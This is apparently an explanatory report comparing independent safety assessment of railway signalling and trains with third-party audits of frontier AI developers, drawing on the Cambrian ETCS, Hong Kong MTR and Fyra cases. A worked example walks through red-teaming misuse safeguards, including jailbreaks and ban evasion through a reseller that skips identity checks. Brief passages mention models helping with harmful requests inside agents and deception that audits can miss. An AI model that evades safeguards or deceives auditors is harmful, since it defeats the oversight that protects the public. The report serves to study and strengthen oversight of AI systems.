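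### What the report contains and whom it binds

Annex III of the regulation requires the report to identify the AsBo and include its plan, scope, limitations, results and conclusions. The results cover the checks it made, any breaches of the regulation and its recommendations, which Jovicic interprets as observations and general advice. The conclusions must state whether the proposer applied the process correctly, whether its results are suitable, and which conditions the users must meet for safe operation. On the ETCS line, one condition might be that signallers never enter speed limits on the backup terminal.

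The AsBo states the limitations of its report so that readers know where not to rely on it. If the AsBo did not examine the trains' brakes, for example, nobody should take its approval of the signalling as approval of the stopping distances. In AI, a developer's redactions can limit what readers learn. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, it assessed how much Anthropic had redacted, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the redactions balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether they were material.

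Article 15 requires the proposer to document unresolved disagreements, but Annex III does not mention them. Jovicic still expects the AsBo to list them in the report, so that an authority or another assessor can find them without searching the proposer's files.

The AsBo has no veto, and Article 15 lets the proposer decide "if and how" to take its conclusions into account. But Article 16 requires the proposer to base its safety declaration on the report as well as its own results, so it cannot simply ignore the report. Jovicic describes a proposer that keeps its existing safety measures despite the AsBo's doubts and monitors them in service. According to the guidance, this should not happen if the AsBo has taken part from the start.

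The report restricts a safety authority more tightly, because the authority needs evidence of substantial risk before it can demand further checks. An open dispute about a possible collision would show the authority where to look for that evidence. If a change needs no authorisation, as with some reorganisations of maintenance, the authority may learn of the dispute only later, during its ordinary supervision. The proposer still has a strong reason to be careful, because after an accident investigators could find both the AsBo's written warning and the proposer's reasons for rejecting it.

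### Professional judgement and checks against requirements

A NoBo answers a narrower question: whether a product meets the specification. If the specification requires an ETCS unit to respond to a certain message within one second, the NoBo examines the test results, and any other competent NoBo should reach the same answer. If the manufacturer disagrees, both sides can refer to the same clause. Such checks work well for parts that must match everywhere, such as the equipment that lets a French train receive messages from Belgian track, but badly where the specification has a gap. For example, it may have no clause about the backup terminal in a particular control room.

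An AsBo can find that gap, but its opinion is harder to reproduce than a measurement and may be easier for a proposer to dispute.

The two methods overlap. If a recognised code of practice covers a hazard, the proposer may treat the risk as acceptable without further analysis. The AsBo still has to judge whether the code suits the hazard. An old rule for placing signals, for example, may be irrelevant when the driver reads a screen in the cab. The regulation requires an independent assessment even when codes of practice cover every hazard.

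Judgement also helps when a conclusion may be right but the argument for it is weak. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, which argued that models up to Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. METR agreed on the basis of other evidence, including its own tests, but found the evidence in the report inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too few participants and overly coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". A reviewer who checked only that the report contained a section on this risk would have missed these problems.

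### Compliance reviews of safety frameworks

Frontier AI has few agreed technical requirements that a body like a NoBo could check. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) propose checking developers against their own safety frameworks, which set out how they will keep catastrophic risks at an acceptable level. Twelve companies had published one by May 2025. In a compliance review, an outsider examines whether the developer follows its framework. A separate adequacy review covers whether the framework is good enough.

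A compliance review of an AI company resembles a check by a Notified Body (NoBo), except that the company writes the requirements and can relax them. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Anthropic's framework with commitments to third-party audits, but urges the company to reverse its retreat from earlier commitments to pause development. A compliance review would test Anthropic against the newer, weaker text.

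Homewood and colleagues expect reviews to have three main benefits. Developers would probably follow their frameworks more closely, because people tend to work better when they expect an audit and may tell an outsider about problems they have kept from senior managers. Customers, governments and rival developers would gain evidence that a company keeps its promises. Rivals are particularly interested in this because some companies define acceptable risk partly by what their competitors have released. Boards and staff would also learn whether the framework works in practice. Most of the evidence for these benefits comes from audits in other industries.

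The proposal acknowledges several problems. Reviewers would see sensitive information, and one study counted 247 security incidents linked to third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Small developers might not be able to afford the fees or spare the staff. Reviewers who want to keep a large client may be too lenient, while mistaken criticism could harm a developer that has done nothing wrong. Employees may withhold information because they fear retaliation, or because they will make money if the company releases a model. Many commitments are also too vague to test. Under Anthropic's framework at the time, the company "may also solicit external expert input" before certain decisions, so it would comply whether or not it consulted anyone.

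A developer can make such commitments testable by turning them into specific controls. If it promises to keep a safety case accurate after release, for example, it can name two people to monitor it, review possible threats every quarter and hold a meeting after each release. A reviewer then tests a random selection of these controls. The results are clear, but the developer could pass every test with a false safety case if both monitors overlooked the same flaw. Under the rail method, an assessor would also choose a serious risk and trace the argument about it to the test data.

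Homewood and colleagues offer three levels of ambition. The table compares the lowest and highest with an AsBo's assessment.

| | Minimalist review | Comprehensive review | AsBo's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Large accounting firm | Large accounting firm with specialists | Accredited or recognised AsBo |
| Evidence | Mainly governance documents | Governance, procedures, daily practice and technical systems | Documents, interviews, observation and vertical slices |
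| Test | The framework as written | Detailed controls | The legal process and the suitability of its results |
| Disclosure | Public learns that a review took place | Public summary, with details for selected parties | Report to the proposer, whose declaration rests on it |
| After an adverse finding | No delay | Developer delays some actions until key areas comply | Proposer may proceed if it justifies its disagreement |
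| Timing | When the developer chooses | Every 12 months | With each significant change |

The yearly schedule is a poor fit for AI because a developer may release several models between reviews. Homewood and colleagues also consider reviews triggered by releases or serious incidents, but they expect developers to resist any review that could delay a release.

### A worked example with misuse safeguards

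Suppose an assessor uses the rail method to judge a developer's claim that its new model's safeguards keep the risk of major cyberattacks by novices below a set threshold. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could argue for such a claim. A red team, paid to get round the safeguards, tries to obtain answers to a set of harmful requests. The developer measures how long this takes and adds time for obstacles it tests separately, such as account bans. It then estimates how many real attackers would persist for that long and how much harm they could do.

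The assessor first needs to understand the model, its safeguards and the people responsible for them. It can compare the developer's file with the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, which recommend that developers state what the safeguards must achieve, describe them, document evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments and justify the overall conclusion. The file describes the developer's own app in detail but has only one line on a cloud company that resells access to the model. The assessor also learns that the head of safeguards reports to the manager responsible for the release date.

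The developer ranks new jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past the safeguards, as the greatest risk and ban evasion as a minor one. The assessor checks the numbers. The red team needed 40 hours to obtain enough harmful answers, and the developer would have banned each member six times in that time. The developer adds 10 hours for each ban, because a banned user has to get past an identity check to open a new account, which brings the total to 100 hours. The threshold corresponds to 80 hours, so the claim fails without the hours added for bans. The assessor therefore puts ban evasion at the top of its plan and does not tell the developer.

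It then takes a vertical slice through the hazard of a banned user returning under another name. The developer identified the hazard, required identity checks, built them into its app and tested them there. But the reseller does not check identities, and opening a new account with it takes one hour. An attacker who used the reseller would need only 46 hours.

The assessor calls the developer the same day and records the finding as high priority. It can report that the evidence does not support the claim for the reseller's customers, but it cannot recommend identity checks. The developer could stop selling through the reseller, block the riskiest requests there or find another solution. It chooses to require identity checks and repeats the test. A new account now takes eight hours, which brings the total to 88 hours. The assessor examines the new evidence and closes the finding.

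Another finding remains open. The red team received a flat fee, so its members had little reason to continue once the easy methods failed. Clymer and colleagues' argument relies on a team that is more competent than the average novice and has good incentives to succeed. The developer replies that its team's skill makes up for the flat fee. The assessor disagrees because the margin is small. If a better-motivated team needed 30 hours instead of 40, the total would fall to 78 hours, below the threshold.

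In its report, the assessor limits its conclusions to novices, one version of the model and the two sales channels. It notes that it did not examine theft of the model, and that the argument assumes the model behaves in tests as it does in use, which is hard to establish for AI. The conclusions will lapse if the developer changes the safeguards or adds another reseller. Brundage and colleagues recommend expiry conditions like these for AI audits, because a finding can become misleading within days or weeks. The assessor concludes that the developer has solved the problem with the reseller but has not yet shown that the risk is below the threshold. It also records the developer's disagreement about the red team.

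The developer could still release the model. A railway proposer in the same position would have to document its reasons and sign a declaration. OpenAI voluntarily did something similar for gpt-oss when it published which of its reviewers' recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected others. It counted nine of METR's 17 recommendations as adopted, while METR counted eight. OpenAI also told METR that it had set internal thresholds in advance for classing a model as a high biological or chemical risk, but did not share them. If the developer in the example similarly withheld the 80-hour figure, the assessor could check how long an attack takes but not whether that is long enough.

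## What do assessors miss when their scope is too narrow?

An assessor can find faults only in what it examines, and its contract largely determines what that is. In Wales, an independent safety assessor (ISA), a notified body (NoBo) and the client all missed a dangerous fault in new signalling, which then went undetected for more than six years. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), the British government body that investigates railway accidents without assigning blame, explains how this happened in *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019).

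### Four trains without speed limits

The Cambrian lines, which run from Shrewsbury to the Welsh coast, have used ETCS instead of lineside signals since 2011, as a pilot for the rest of Britain. A computer called the radio block centre, in the control centre at Machynlleth, sends each train its permission to proceed and its maximum speed. In October 2017 the coastal section had seven temporary speed limits, all meant to give people at level crossings enough time to see a train coming. No trackside signs repeated these limits.

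Just after 23:00 on 19 October, the radio block centre restarted itself. A train had requested a stretch of track that it had already released to another train, and the software restarts when such conflicts occur. Staff were used to these restarts because they happened 10 to 12 times a year. Each restart erased the temporary speed limits from the radio block centre's memory, and a second computer, the GEST server, was supposed to send them again, but this time it did not. The signallers' screen showed every limit as active, so they allowed trains to run.

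Three trains used the line the next morning without any driver reporting a problem. At about 10:02 a fourth train passed through a 30 km/h limit near Barmouth at about 80 km/h. Nobody was hurt, but if people at a crossing can see 100 metres of track, the higher speed cuts their warning from 12 seconds to 4.5. The driver then reported a fault with the cab display, and a technician discovered that no train was receiving the temporary limits.

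### One thread with two jobs

The GEST server's software consisted of several smaller programs, called threads. One exchanged data with the radio block centre and another with the signallers' terminal. The "Operation thread" sat between them and supplied the speed limits to the radio block centre. It also compared the radio block centre's limits with those the signallers had entered, and updated the signallers' screen.

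Because the Operation thread had stopped, the radio block centre received no limits after its restart, and the terminal was not updated to show this. The thread sent the terminal only changes, so the terminal kept displaying the green flags from before the restart. The other two threads continued to confirm twice a second that their connections worked, so no alarm sounded. Nothing monitored the Operation thread itself. Its failure would have produced a brief error message, but on a terminal in an equipment room where nobody normally works.

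In laboratory tests, a corrupted entry in GEST's database stopped the thread in this way. RAIB considers this the probable cause but could not confirm it, because staff had deleted the database and overwritten the logs while restoring the service.

The design relied on the signallers to catch such a failure. European specifications required SIL 4 for the control of train speed, but GEST met only SIL 2. Its manufacturer, Ansaldo STS, tried to compensate by having signallers compare the screen with a printed list after every restart. This check works only if the screen gets its information by a different route from the one that uploads the limits. Otherwise a single failure can both remove the limits and hide their absence.

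Nobody had written that requirement down. Ansaldo's engineers in France prepared the software specification, and a team in Spain developed the software. RAIB thinks the Spanish team probably did not know that the two routes had to be separate. Ansaldo's hazard log did include a requirement that the screen always match the data in the radio block centre, but the test assigned to it could not show whether the software complied.

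### The finding that the assessor closed

GEST did not have the separate safety case that the CENELEC standard for signalling electronics calls for when a product is reusable. Ansaldo had adapted it from a Spanish high-speed line for the Cambrian lines and, at about the same time, for a French high-speed line between the Paris area and Strasbourg. The Cambrian safety documents stated that the French version met its safety requirements, and then analysed the differences between the French and Cambrian versions. They did not mention that the French design was unfinished.

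Lloyd's Register Rail, the ISA, noticed part of the problem and raised an observation in category 1, its most serious, because it had seen no report of a full independent assessment of the correct French version. Ansaldo replied that GEST had no product safety case because SNCF, the French state railway, had not asked for one. Ansaldo instead offered SNCF's review of a safety document on the whole French signalling system. SNCF had raised five issues relevant to GEST and closed them all after Ansaldo responded. Lloyd's Register Rail concluded that SNCF had independently assessed GEST and left no significant issue open, so it closed its observation.

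SNCF had done its review before the French line opened, and the design later changed. In France, maintenance staff entered the temporary limits from a terminal far from the signallers. Having them check the limits at the signallers' request after every restart would have been inconvenient, so the project moved the limits into memory that survives a restart. This also happened to remove the weakness that remained in Wales.

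Lloyd's Register Rail could have asked Ansaldo for more evidence, or left the observation open for Network Rail's review panel, which decided whether to accept the system. RAIB thinks the panel might then have demanded more assurance. It also thinks the missing safety case would probably have exposed the design's shortcomings if Ansaldo had prepared it rigorously. Hitachi STS, which has since absorbed Ansaldo STS, told RAIB that such a safety case would have been impossible because GEST was based on commercially available hardware and software.

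The other checks had the same gap. GEST lay outside the part of the system covered by the EU's technical specification, so the NoBo did not have to examine in detail how it worked. The ISA had to review the safety documents, but its remit did not include critically assessing GEST's system and software requirements, which should have specified separate routes for the data.

Under the European standards, the client had to help develop and review those requirements. Network Rail, which owns the track and was buying the system, reviewed them without noticing the omission and also countersigned the GEST safety report. It had little experience of ETCS at the time and had hired contractors who knew the technology from other projects, but RAIB believes it probably still lacked the expertise to review GEST's requirements rigorously enough.

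### What changed afterwards

Staff at Machynlleth soon began entering every temporary limit by hand after a restart and sending a test train to check them. RAIB made five recommendations. It asked Network Rail to write a mandatory procedure for buying safety-critical software, covering the assessor's role and the reuse of products accepted elsewhere. It asked Hitachi to review its safety processes and make sure that the radio block centre held the right limits after a restart. The other two were about keeping data after a failure and sharing lessons across the industry.

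RAIB also advised assessors to find out how thorough another body's review was and what it covered before accepting its conclusions, since that body may have examined the product at a different stage or against different requirements. Ricardo, the successor to Lloyd's Register Rail, told RAIB that it had made its methods more systematic while preparing for accreditation. Its assessors now check that designers have written down their assumptions and have evidence for each safety requirement.

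The industry introduced a new standard in response to the recommendation on clients. Stewart (2023), writing for Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, explains that the standard mostly collects practices that projects should already have been following. Network Rail's licence requires it to follow this standard or an equivalent. The technical remedy came into use in May 2022, four and a half years after the incident. It keeps the limits in permanent memory, as in France.

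Network Rail tested the new version, but Stewart (2024) notes that these tests were not a significant part of the case for the software's integrity, because conventional testing cannot guarantee how software will behave. That case rests on compliance with software development standards, and a certification body assessed that compliance. So the remedy still depends on an assessor examining the right documents closely enough.

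### A collision during testing

In Hong Kong, an assessor warned repeatedly about new signalling software, but its remit did not cover whether trains could safely take part in tests. At 02:44 on 18 March 2019, two trains collided at a crossover near Central station while the rail operator, MTR, was rehearsing a computer failure. One train was entering the station at 19 km/h and the other was leaving at 31 km/h. Both drivers went to hospital and were discharged the same day.

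The city's railway regulator, the Electrical and Mechanical Services Department (EMSD), investigated with the help of outside experts. EMSD's *Incident of the New Signalling System Testing on MTR Tsuen Wan Line* (2019) found that the fault lay in a third control computer. Most such systems have two, which hold the same data, but this one had a third to take over if both failed. To stop one piece of bad data from disabling all three, the designers had the third computer rebuild some of its data itself, including the list of places where two trains' paths conflict. A programming error made in July 2017 prevented it from doing so. When it took over, it had no record of the conflict at the crossover and let both trains in.

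The ISA, Arthur D. Little, had reported in October 2018 that defects in the safety assurance could lead to dangerous incidents. In February 2019, and again 13 days before the collision, it told MTR that it was not convinced the system fully met international standards. It considered the chance of an unsafe incident unacceptably high. MTR postponed the opening by six months but continued its night-time rehearsals. The ninth rehearsal, which ended in the collision, involved 34 trains.

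MTR had hired the assessor to confirm that the system was safe before it carried passengers. The scope excluded "readiness for testing", whether with one train or many. TPD System Asia, a consultancy that advised EMSD, concluded that because of this narrow remit, MTR ran the rehearsals on unverified software without enough safety controls. People had also misread a slide presentation as authority to go ahead, and MTR had not shared the assessor's latest findings with EMSD.

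An assessor responsible for the tests would have had enough reason to refuse to certify a rehearsal with 34 trains, even without finding the programming error, because the supplier had never fully simulated conflicting routes after a switch to the third computer. A wider remit might not have uncovered the error itself. EMSD's advisers thought that even an independent software audit planned for February could have missed it. Roderick Smith, another of the experts, pointed out that nobody had clearly advised MTR to stop testing.

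MTR later extended the assessor's work to the safety certification of train tests on the line. A paper for the Hong Kong Legislative Council (2021) stated that MTR would consider resuming the tests only after its own consultant and the contractor's had certified the software and EMSD had endorsed the result. MTR's *Independent Safety Assessor for Signalling System for TME and HSK*, a contract for another signalling project, also includes testing and commissioning in the assessor's scope. The government approved the Tsuen Wan line's new system for service from 15 March 2026, according to TVB News' *New signaling system for MTR Tsuen Wan Line* (2026).

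AI developers also run tests that can cause harm. To find out whether a model can hack into a company, they may remove its safeguards and give it tools and a practice network. If someone leaves that network connected to the internet, the model could attack real companies months before its release. An assessor that only judges whether the finished model is safe for customers has no reason to inspect the network. METR's review of the tests on gpt-oss had a similar limit, because its terms did not cover recommendations on how OpenAI secured the version it had deliberately made dangerous.

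### Components between remits

Each limit on the Cambrian assessors' work was reasonable on its own. A NoBo certifies equipment that must work with trains from other countries, and the GEST screen, used to enter speed limits in Wales, did not have to. The danger came from the connection between the screen and the radio block centre, because signallers relied on the screen to see which speed limits the centre held. In a RAIB statement on the investigation, Simon French, the Chief Inspector of Rail Accidents, described digital systems as collections of "black boxes", some bought off the shelf or imported from another application. He doubted that the industry always knows how they will behave once connected.

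Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors" in AI audits, in which an auditor examines only part of a company or system and draws the wrong conclusion about the whole. A system can be unsafe even if its parts are safe. For example, a model may refuse a harmful request in an ordinary chat but help carry it out as part of an agent that chains together many smaller tasks. Testing a model alone can also make a system look more dangerous than it is, if strong controls keep a worrying model safe.

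An assessment can easily leave out a developer's internal use of its models. A developer has many models and versions, including research models and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor might show that the public chatbot is well controlled while the company's engineers use a more capable version that can change its code. A favourable report on the chatbot would be accurate, but readers would learn little from it about the larger risk.

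An assessor who examines only one part of a company can miss risks in another. A developer can protect its public service with strict identity checks and usage limits while storing the model on a poorly secured server. A thief who copied the model could run it without the safeguards the auditor tested. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to consider a company's models, computing hardware and management together, with one lead auditor responsible for the whole even when specialists do parts of the work. Apollo Research, METR and Transluce each have a separate scope at OpenAI, so someone has to compare those scopes to find out what none of them covers.

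However, an auditor that must understand an entire company will have less time for each system, and may miss a fault that a narrower examination would have found. The Cambrian fault was in one thread of one program, and an assessor looking at Network Rail's management in general could easily have missed it. A lead auditor can reduce this risk by first tracing how the parts depend on one another and then choosing a few connections to examine closely.

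### Reliance on another assessor's review

Assessors have to reuse one another's work, because repeating every examination would be slow and expensive. EU law requires an AsBo to accept an earlier AsBo's report when the conditions of use and the criteria for acceptable risk match. GEST would have had difficulty meeting that test. In Wales, signallers entered the limits and had to check them after each restart, whereas in France maintenance staff entered them and the final design needed no such check.

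The SNCF review also didn't answer Lloyd's Register Rail's question, which was whether anyone had fully assessed this version of GEST. The review consisted of a client's comments on a document about a much larger system. SNCF's closure of its five issues was evidence about those issues, but not about a shared thread that SNCF may never have considered.

An AI assessor could make the same mistake with another assessor's test results. Suppose a biosecurity organisation finds in March that a model gives novices little help with dangerous pathogens. In June another assessor cites the finding in a review of the developer's new research agent. If the agent uses the same model but can also search scientific databases and run software, the March result is not enough to show that the agent gives novices little help. The second assessor should establish which version the first one tested, with which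 tools and safeguards, and for how long.

Security reviews need similar care. AI companies can hire established firms to test their defences against theft, but such a firm may not look for data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the material used to train a model. A lead auditor who learned only that the company had passed a security test would know about as little as Lloyd's Register Rail knew about GEST. Brundage and colleagues want the lead auditor to see the security firm's findings and check them for omissions such as data poisoning.

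### Changes after the assessment

An assessment describes a system at a particular time, and AI systems change far more often than railway signalling. Even if the model stays the same, a developer can alter its standing instructions, the filters on its answers, its access to tools or the rules for choosing which model handles a request. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift. Small changes can matter a great deal. A filter might block 99 of every 100 harmful requests when it is audited. If the developer then relaxes it to reduce complaints and it blocks only 95, five times as many harmful requests get through as the audit measured.

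They propose matching the frequency of assessment to the speed of change. An auditor would examine slow-moving matters, such as management and safety culture, once or twice a year. New training runs, releases and serious incidents would each trigger a review, and automated monitoring would track changes in the behaviour of the public service.

Monitoring of this kind would have missed the important change in the Cambrian case. GEST in Wales had not changed, but its safety argument relied on a French product that had. AI developers often argue similarly that a new model is safe because it resembles an earlier one. If a developer later finds and corrects a flaw in the earlier model, the argument for the new model needs to be reviewed, even though the new model itself has not changed. An assessor can prepare for this by listing the other products its conclusion depends on and asking the developer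 to report changes to any of them.

### Who decides that a change is significant?

If a railway proposer wrongly classes a change as minor, the AsBo does not assess the change, because it does not review the classification. The safety authority may not read the proposer's written justification until a later inspection, when trains may already be using the changed system.

Suppose a railway replaces the database that stores its temporary speed limits with a newer version. The engineers regard this as routine maintenance because the signallers' screens look the same and the old version is easy to restore. They class the change as not significant, so nobody outside the project checks what would happen if the new database handled a corrupted entry differently.

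Railways alter their equipment constantly, and an outside assessment of every new cable would delay useful repairs, so somebody has to decide which changes are significant. The proposer knows the system best, and the AsBo would have a conflict of interest if it made the decision, because it earns more when a change counts as significant. But the proposer saves time and money by deciding that a change is not significant, and even an honest proposer may misjudge a risk it does not understand.

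Ansaldo made this kind of misjudgement when it decided not to add permanent memory to the Cambrian system after the French project had adopted it. It considered the memory unnecessary because the signallers' screen would reveal any missing limits, but the fault could freeze that screen. In another Hong Kong case, Siemens and MTR found a fault in the new signalling for the East Rail line, identified a correction and treated the matter as temporarily resolved without escalating it. According to International Railway Journal's *Hong Kong East Rail Line signalling upgrade to launch following review*, an investigation panel called that judgement "flawed" and found that Siemens should have supplied a full investigation of the fault's probability and impact.

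Changes can also look less important separately than they are together. Felix Schmid, another expert who advised EMSD, observed that introducing a new type of train control on a working railway and adding a third computer would each count as a major change. The people involved on the Tsuen Wan line had not realised how critical the combination was. MTR had specified a backup computer in the contract, according to the Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Updated background brief on upgrading signalling system for railway lines* (2021). By 2021 the government planned to open the line with only the first two computers. Under the EU regulation, it is the proposer who must consider whether earlier small changes have added up.

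AI developers have even more freedom. Brundage and colleagues note that there is no consensus on how large a change in a model's abilities should trigger a new audit. Under the EU's Code of Practice, the developer also makes the first judgement on whether a new model compares well enough with an earlier one to skip outside evaluation. A company could release ten updates in a year, each slightly more capable than the last, and judge every one too similar to its predecessor to need an outside assessor.

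Brundage and colleagues recommend expiry conditions for audits, which could define in advance what counts as a material change. The developer would still have to report its changes honestly, but it could no longer choose a definition afterwards to get the answer it wanted.

### AI Assurance Levels

Two audits can reach equally favourable conclusions on very different evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this difference. At a higher level, the auditor has examined more of the company, relied less on its statements and can be more confident in the conclusion, whether or not it is favourable.

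| Level | Typical audit | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months on one system, with some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps in documents | Differences between documents and practice; undisclosed systems |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months, with safety cases, training records and staff interviews | Careless practices; selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment |
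| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access to models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; changes that invalidate earlier findings | Very sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks, including hardware tests and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, even about fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

An AAL-1 auditor might report that in three weeks of testing it found no sign that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, it could add that it had repeated the company's own tests and confirmed staff followed the release procedure. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate, with much uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more.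 AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year, and neither was feasible when they wrote in January 2026.

The levels do not fit every arrangement neatly. METR's access at Anthropic goes well beyond AAL-1 but falls short of AAL-3, because Anthropic normally withholds its models' architecture.

### The levels applied to the Cambrian line

Lloyd's Register Rail's treatment of GEST was close to AAL-1. The firm worked from documents and accepted the supplier's evidence that someone else had assessed the product. From an AAL-1 label, Network Rail's panel would have known that this part of the assessment rested largely on what Ansaldo had supplied, and might then have asked who had examined GEST directly. The label could have had much the same effect as leaving the category 1 observation open, though it would not have revealed the fault.

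At AAL-2, the assessor would have had to verify most or all of the safety case from direct evidence. It would probably have found that the French design was unfinished and that nobody had analysed what would happen if the Operation thread failed. Repeating Ansaldo's tests would have helped much less. The test of the signallers' screen did not address the failure, so a second team could have run it correctly and got the same reassuring result. The assessor would have had to ask whether the test could show that the requirement was met, as an AsBo does when it takes a vertical slice through a serious hazard.

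At AAL-3, the assessor could also have read the software and seen that one thread served both the radio block centre and the screen. Its scope would have covered all of Ansaldo's activities, including the French project, so it could have learned of the move to permanent memory and asked why the Welsh system did not need the same change. Even then, someone would have had to choose GEST from among all the company's products for close examination.

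AAL-4 would have added little, since its extra checks mainly guard against deception. RAIB attributes the fault to a lack of understanding within Ansaldo and describes no attempt to mislead. Even if an inspector had arrived unannounced and questioned every engineer, the engineers would have answered honestly without knowing that the two jobs depended on the same thread.

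## How did the Fyra trains come to be certified?

On 6 July 2012 the Dutch railway inspectorate approved the Fyra, a new high-speed train for the route between Amsterdam and Brussels. The operators took the trains out of service in January 2013 after snow and ice damaged them. A parliamentary committee of inquiry held public hearings in 2015 and reported that October. Its report, published by Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch state's official publisher, explains how a private certifier and a public authority both came to approve the train.

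The assessors on the Cambrian line missed a fault in a component that nobody had asked them to examine closely. The Fyra's certifier, by contrast, had to examine the manufacturer's factories in Italy, where much of the trouble began, and it carried out eight audits there before the train's admission. Over the same years, inspectors from the certifier's sister company reported from those factories that the manufacturer often ignored its quality procedures.

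### From order to withdrawal

NS, the state-owned Dutch railway group, ordered the trains through a leasing subsidiary in Ireland. AnsaldoBreda, an Italian manufacturer, was due to deliver them in 2007 but was five years late. Passenger services began in September 2012 between Amsterdam and Rotterdam, and later reached Brussels.

In January 2013 plating and large lumps of ice came off the trains, and horns stopped working. Snow got into electrical cabinets, and the door steps stopped working, so staff had to lock them. The inspector who had authorised the train later agreed that a large piece of metal under a wheel could cause a derailment. Other incidents were unrelated to the weather. A door came loose, a cable tore and side hatches fell open, all because of poor assembly, according to AnsaldoBreda's own analyses. NS gave up on the Fyra on 3 June 2013.

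### Lloyd's Register on both sides of the contract

In July 2004 AnsaldoBreda hired NedTrain Consulting as its NoBo to certify the train against European and Dutch requirements. The firm then belonged to NS, so the manufacturer was paying a subsidiary of its customer to judge its product. Lloyd's Register, the group that also assessed the Cambrian signalling, bought the firm in October 2006. Lloyd's Register moved the certification work to Lloyd's Register Nederland and did its advisory work under the name Lloyd's Register Rail Europe.

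Between them, the Lloyd's companies and their predecessor worked for nearly everyone involved:

| Work on the Fyra | Client |
|---|---|
| Advice during the tender | The operator, an NS subsidiary |
| Certification of design and production | AnsaldoBreda |
| Quality inspection during construction | NS's leasing company |
| Running the test trips in the Netherlands | AnsaldoBreda |
| Help with the application for authorisation | The operator |
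| Advice on reliability, from late 2012 | NS's maintenance company |

The two company names meant more to outsiders than to staff. Lloyd's Register Nederland had no railway employees of its own and borrowed engineers from its sister company. Lloyd's separated the work by person, so an engineer who had designed or advised on something in a project was not supposed to certify that project. Time-sheet codes recorded who had done what, and from 2010 staff also signed declarations that they had no conflict of interest. The company handbook allowed exceptions if the two jobs were in entirely different technical fields and the engineer had not represented the client's interests. The rules also allowed people to switch roles over time, as the project's first certification manager did when he later worked for the operator.

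### Checking every train or auditing the factory

European rules allowed two ways to certify production. The NoBo could check every finished train, or it could audit the manufacturer's quality management system, the written procedures and internal checks meant to ensure that each train matches the approved design. A manufacturer could choose the audits if its system was already certified under ISO 9001, the general international standard for quality management. AnsaldoBreda's system was certified, and the company chose the audits.

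The certification manager, Mr Borger, defended this choice at a hearing on 3 June 2015, according to the lower house's transcript (Tweede Kamer, *Stenografisch verslag van een openbaar verhoor*, 2015). He said that AnsaldoBreda had asked for a quotation for these procedures and that Lloyd's had not advised on them. He knew of no project at his company in which anyone had checked every train. A committee member replied that the European coordination group of certifiers recommended system audits mainly for large numbers of identical products, whereas the Fyra series had only nineteen trains. Borger did not know of the recommendation, but pointed out that another international high-speed train, with a series of seventeen, had gone through the same kind of procedure.

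The group's recommendation makes sense. Workers who make thousands of identical valves have time to settle into a routine, and an auditor who confirms that routine learns something about every valve. Production of only nineteen trains may be nearly over before the routine is stable. Later investigations found that the Fyras differed from one another, which an effective quality system should prevent.

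Two Lloyd's auditors visited AnsaldoBreda for two days about once a year, the legal minimum. They agreed the general subject with the company beforehand and named the people they wanted to interview, but did not disclose which samples they would check. They spent between half a day and a day in the production area. More visits would have required more money and staff time from AnsaldoBreda, and Lloyd's had set out the audit plan in its quotation. The rules also allowed unannounced visits, but Lloyd's made none. Borger explained that an auditor who arrives unannounced may find nobody there, but he conceded to the chair that the auditor could learn something from that too.

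Reviewers of frontier AI developers could face a similar choice. In the compliance reviews that Homewood and colleagues propose, an outsider might confirm that a company has a procedure for testing each model before release and that managers sign the forms. If engineers skip half the tests whenever a release is late, a reviewer who visits once a year by appointment could easily miss it. Repeating the tests on one recent model would be more likely to reveal the problem.

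### What the sister company's inspectors saw

NS's leasing company had its own inspectors in the factories, supplied by Lloyd's Register Rail Europe. One of them, Mr Jonkers, spent eight years on the project, alternating with colleagues in stays of about two weeks in Italy. His hearing took place two days before Borger's, and both transcripts are titled *Stenografisch verslag van een openbaar verhoor* (Tweede Kamer, 2015).

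Jonkers said that the quality system was perfect on paper but that people often did not follow it. He gave welding as an example. A welder works from a written specification for the equipment, settings and materials. A welder who cannot follow it in practice should report this so that someone can correct it. At AnsaldoBreda, people often failed to report such problems, and the inspectors then found faults that the company's own checks should have caught.

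His team could go anywhere in the factory but could not stop production. It could hold a train back at only one point, before delivery to the Netherlands. Jonkers noticed that AnsaldoBreda offered more work for inspection when the inspectors were away for longer periods. The team reported all this to the leasing company, which complained to AnsaldoBreda and threatened legal action but did not intervene in construction. The leasing company's contract made AnsaldoBreda responsible for delivering finished trains, and the leasing company did not want to take over any of that responsibility.

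### Did the certifier know?

Borger testified that the certifier never received Jonkers's reports. He said that the two assignments were completely separate and that he had first learned of the reports' contents from the hearing that week. The Officiële bekendmakingen account of the certification does not contradict him, but it shows that the certifier had itself found serious problems.

The first audit, in April 2007, was favourable. A year later the auditors found the Naples factory untidy, with parts lying outside that might have been stock or scrap. Naples sent the bogies, the wheeled frames under the carriages, to Pistoia, where workers fitted them to the trains. In June 2009 the auditors found that the list of unfinished work sent with the bogies did not match the list in Pistoia. Lloyd's classed this as serious and scheduled an extra audit in Naples.

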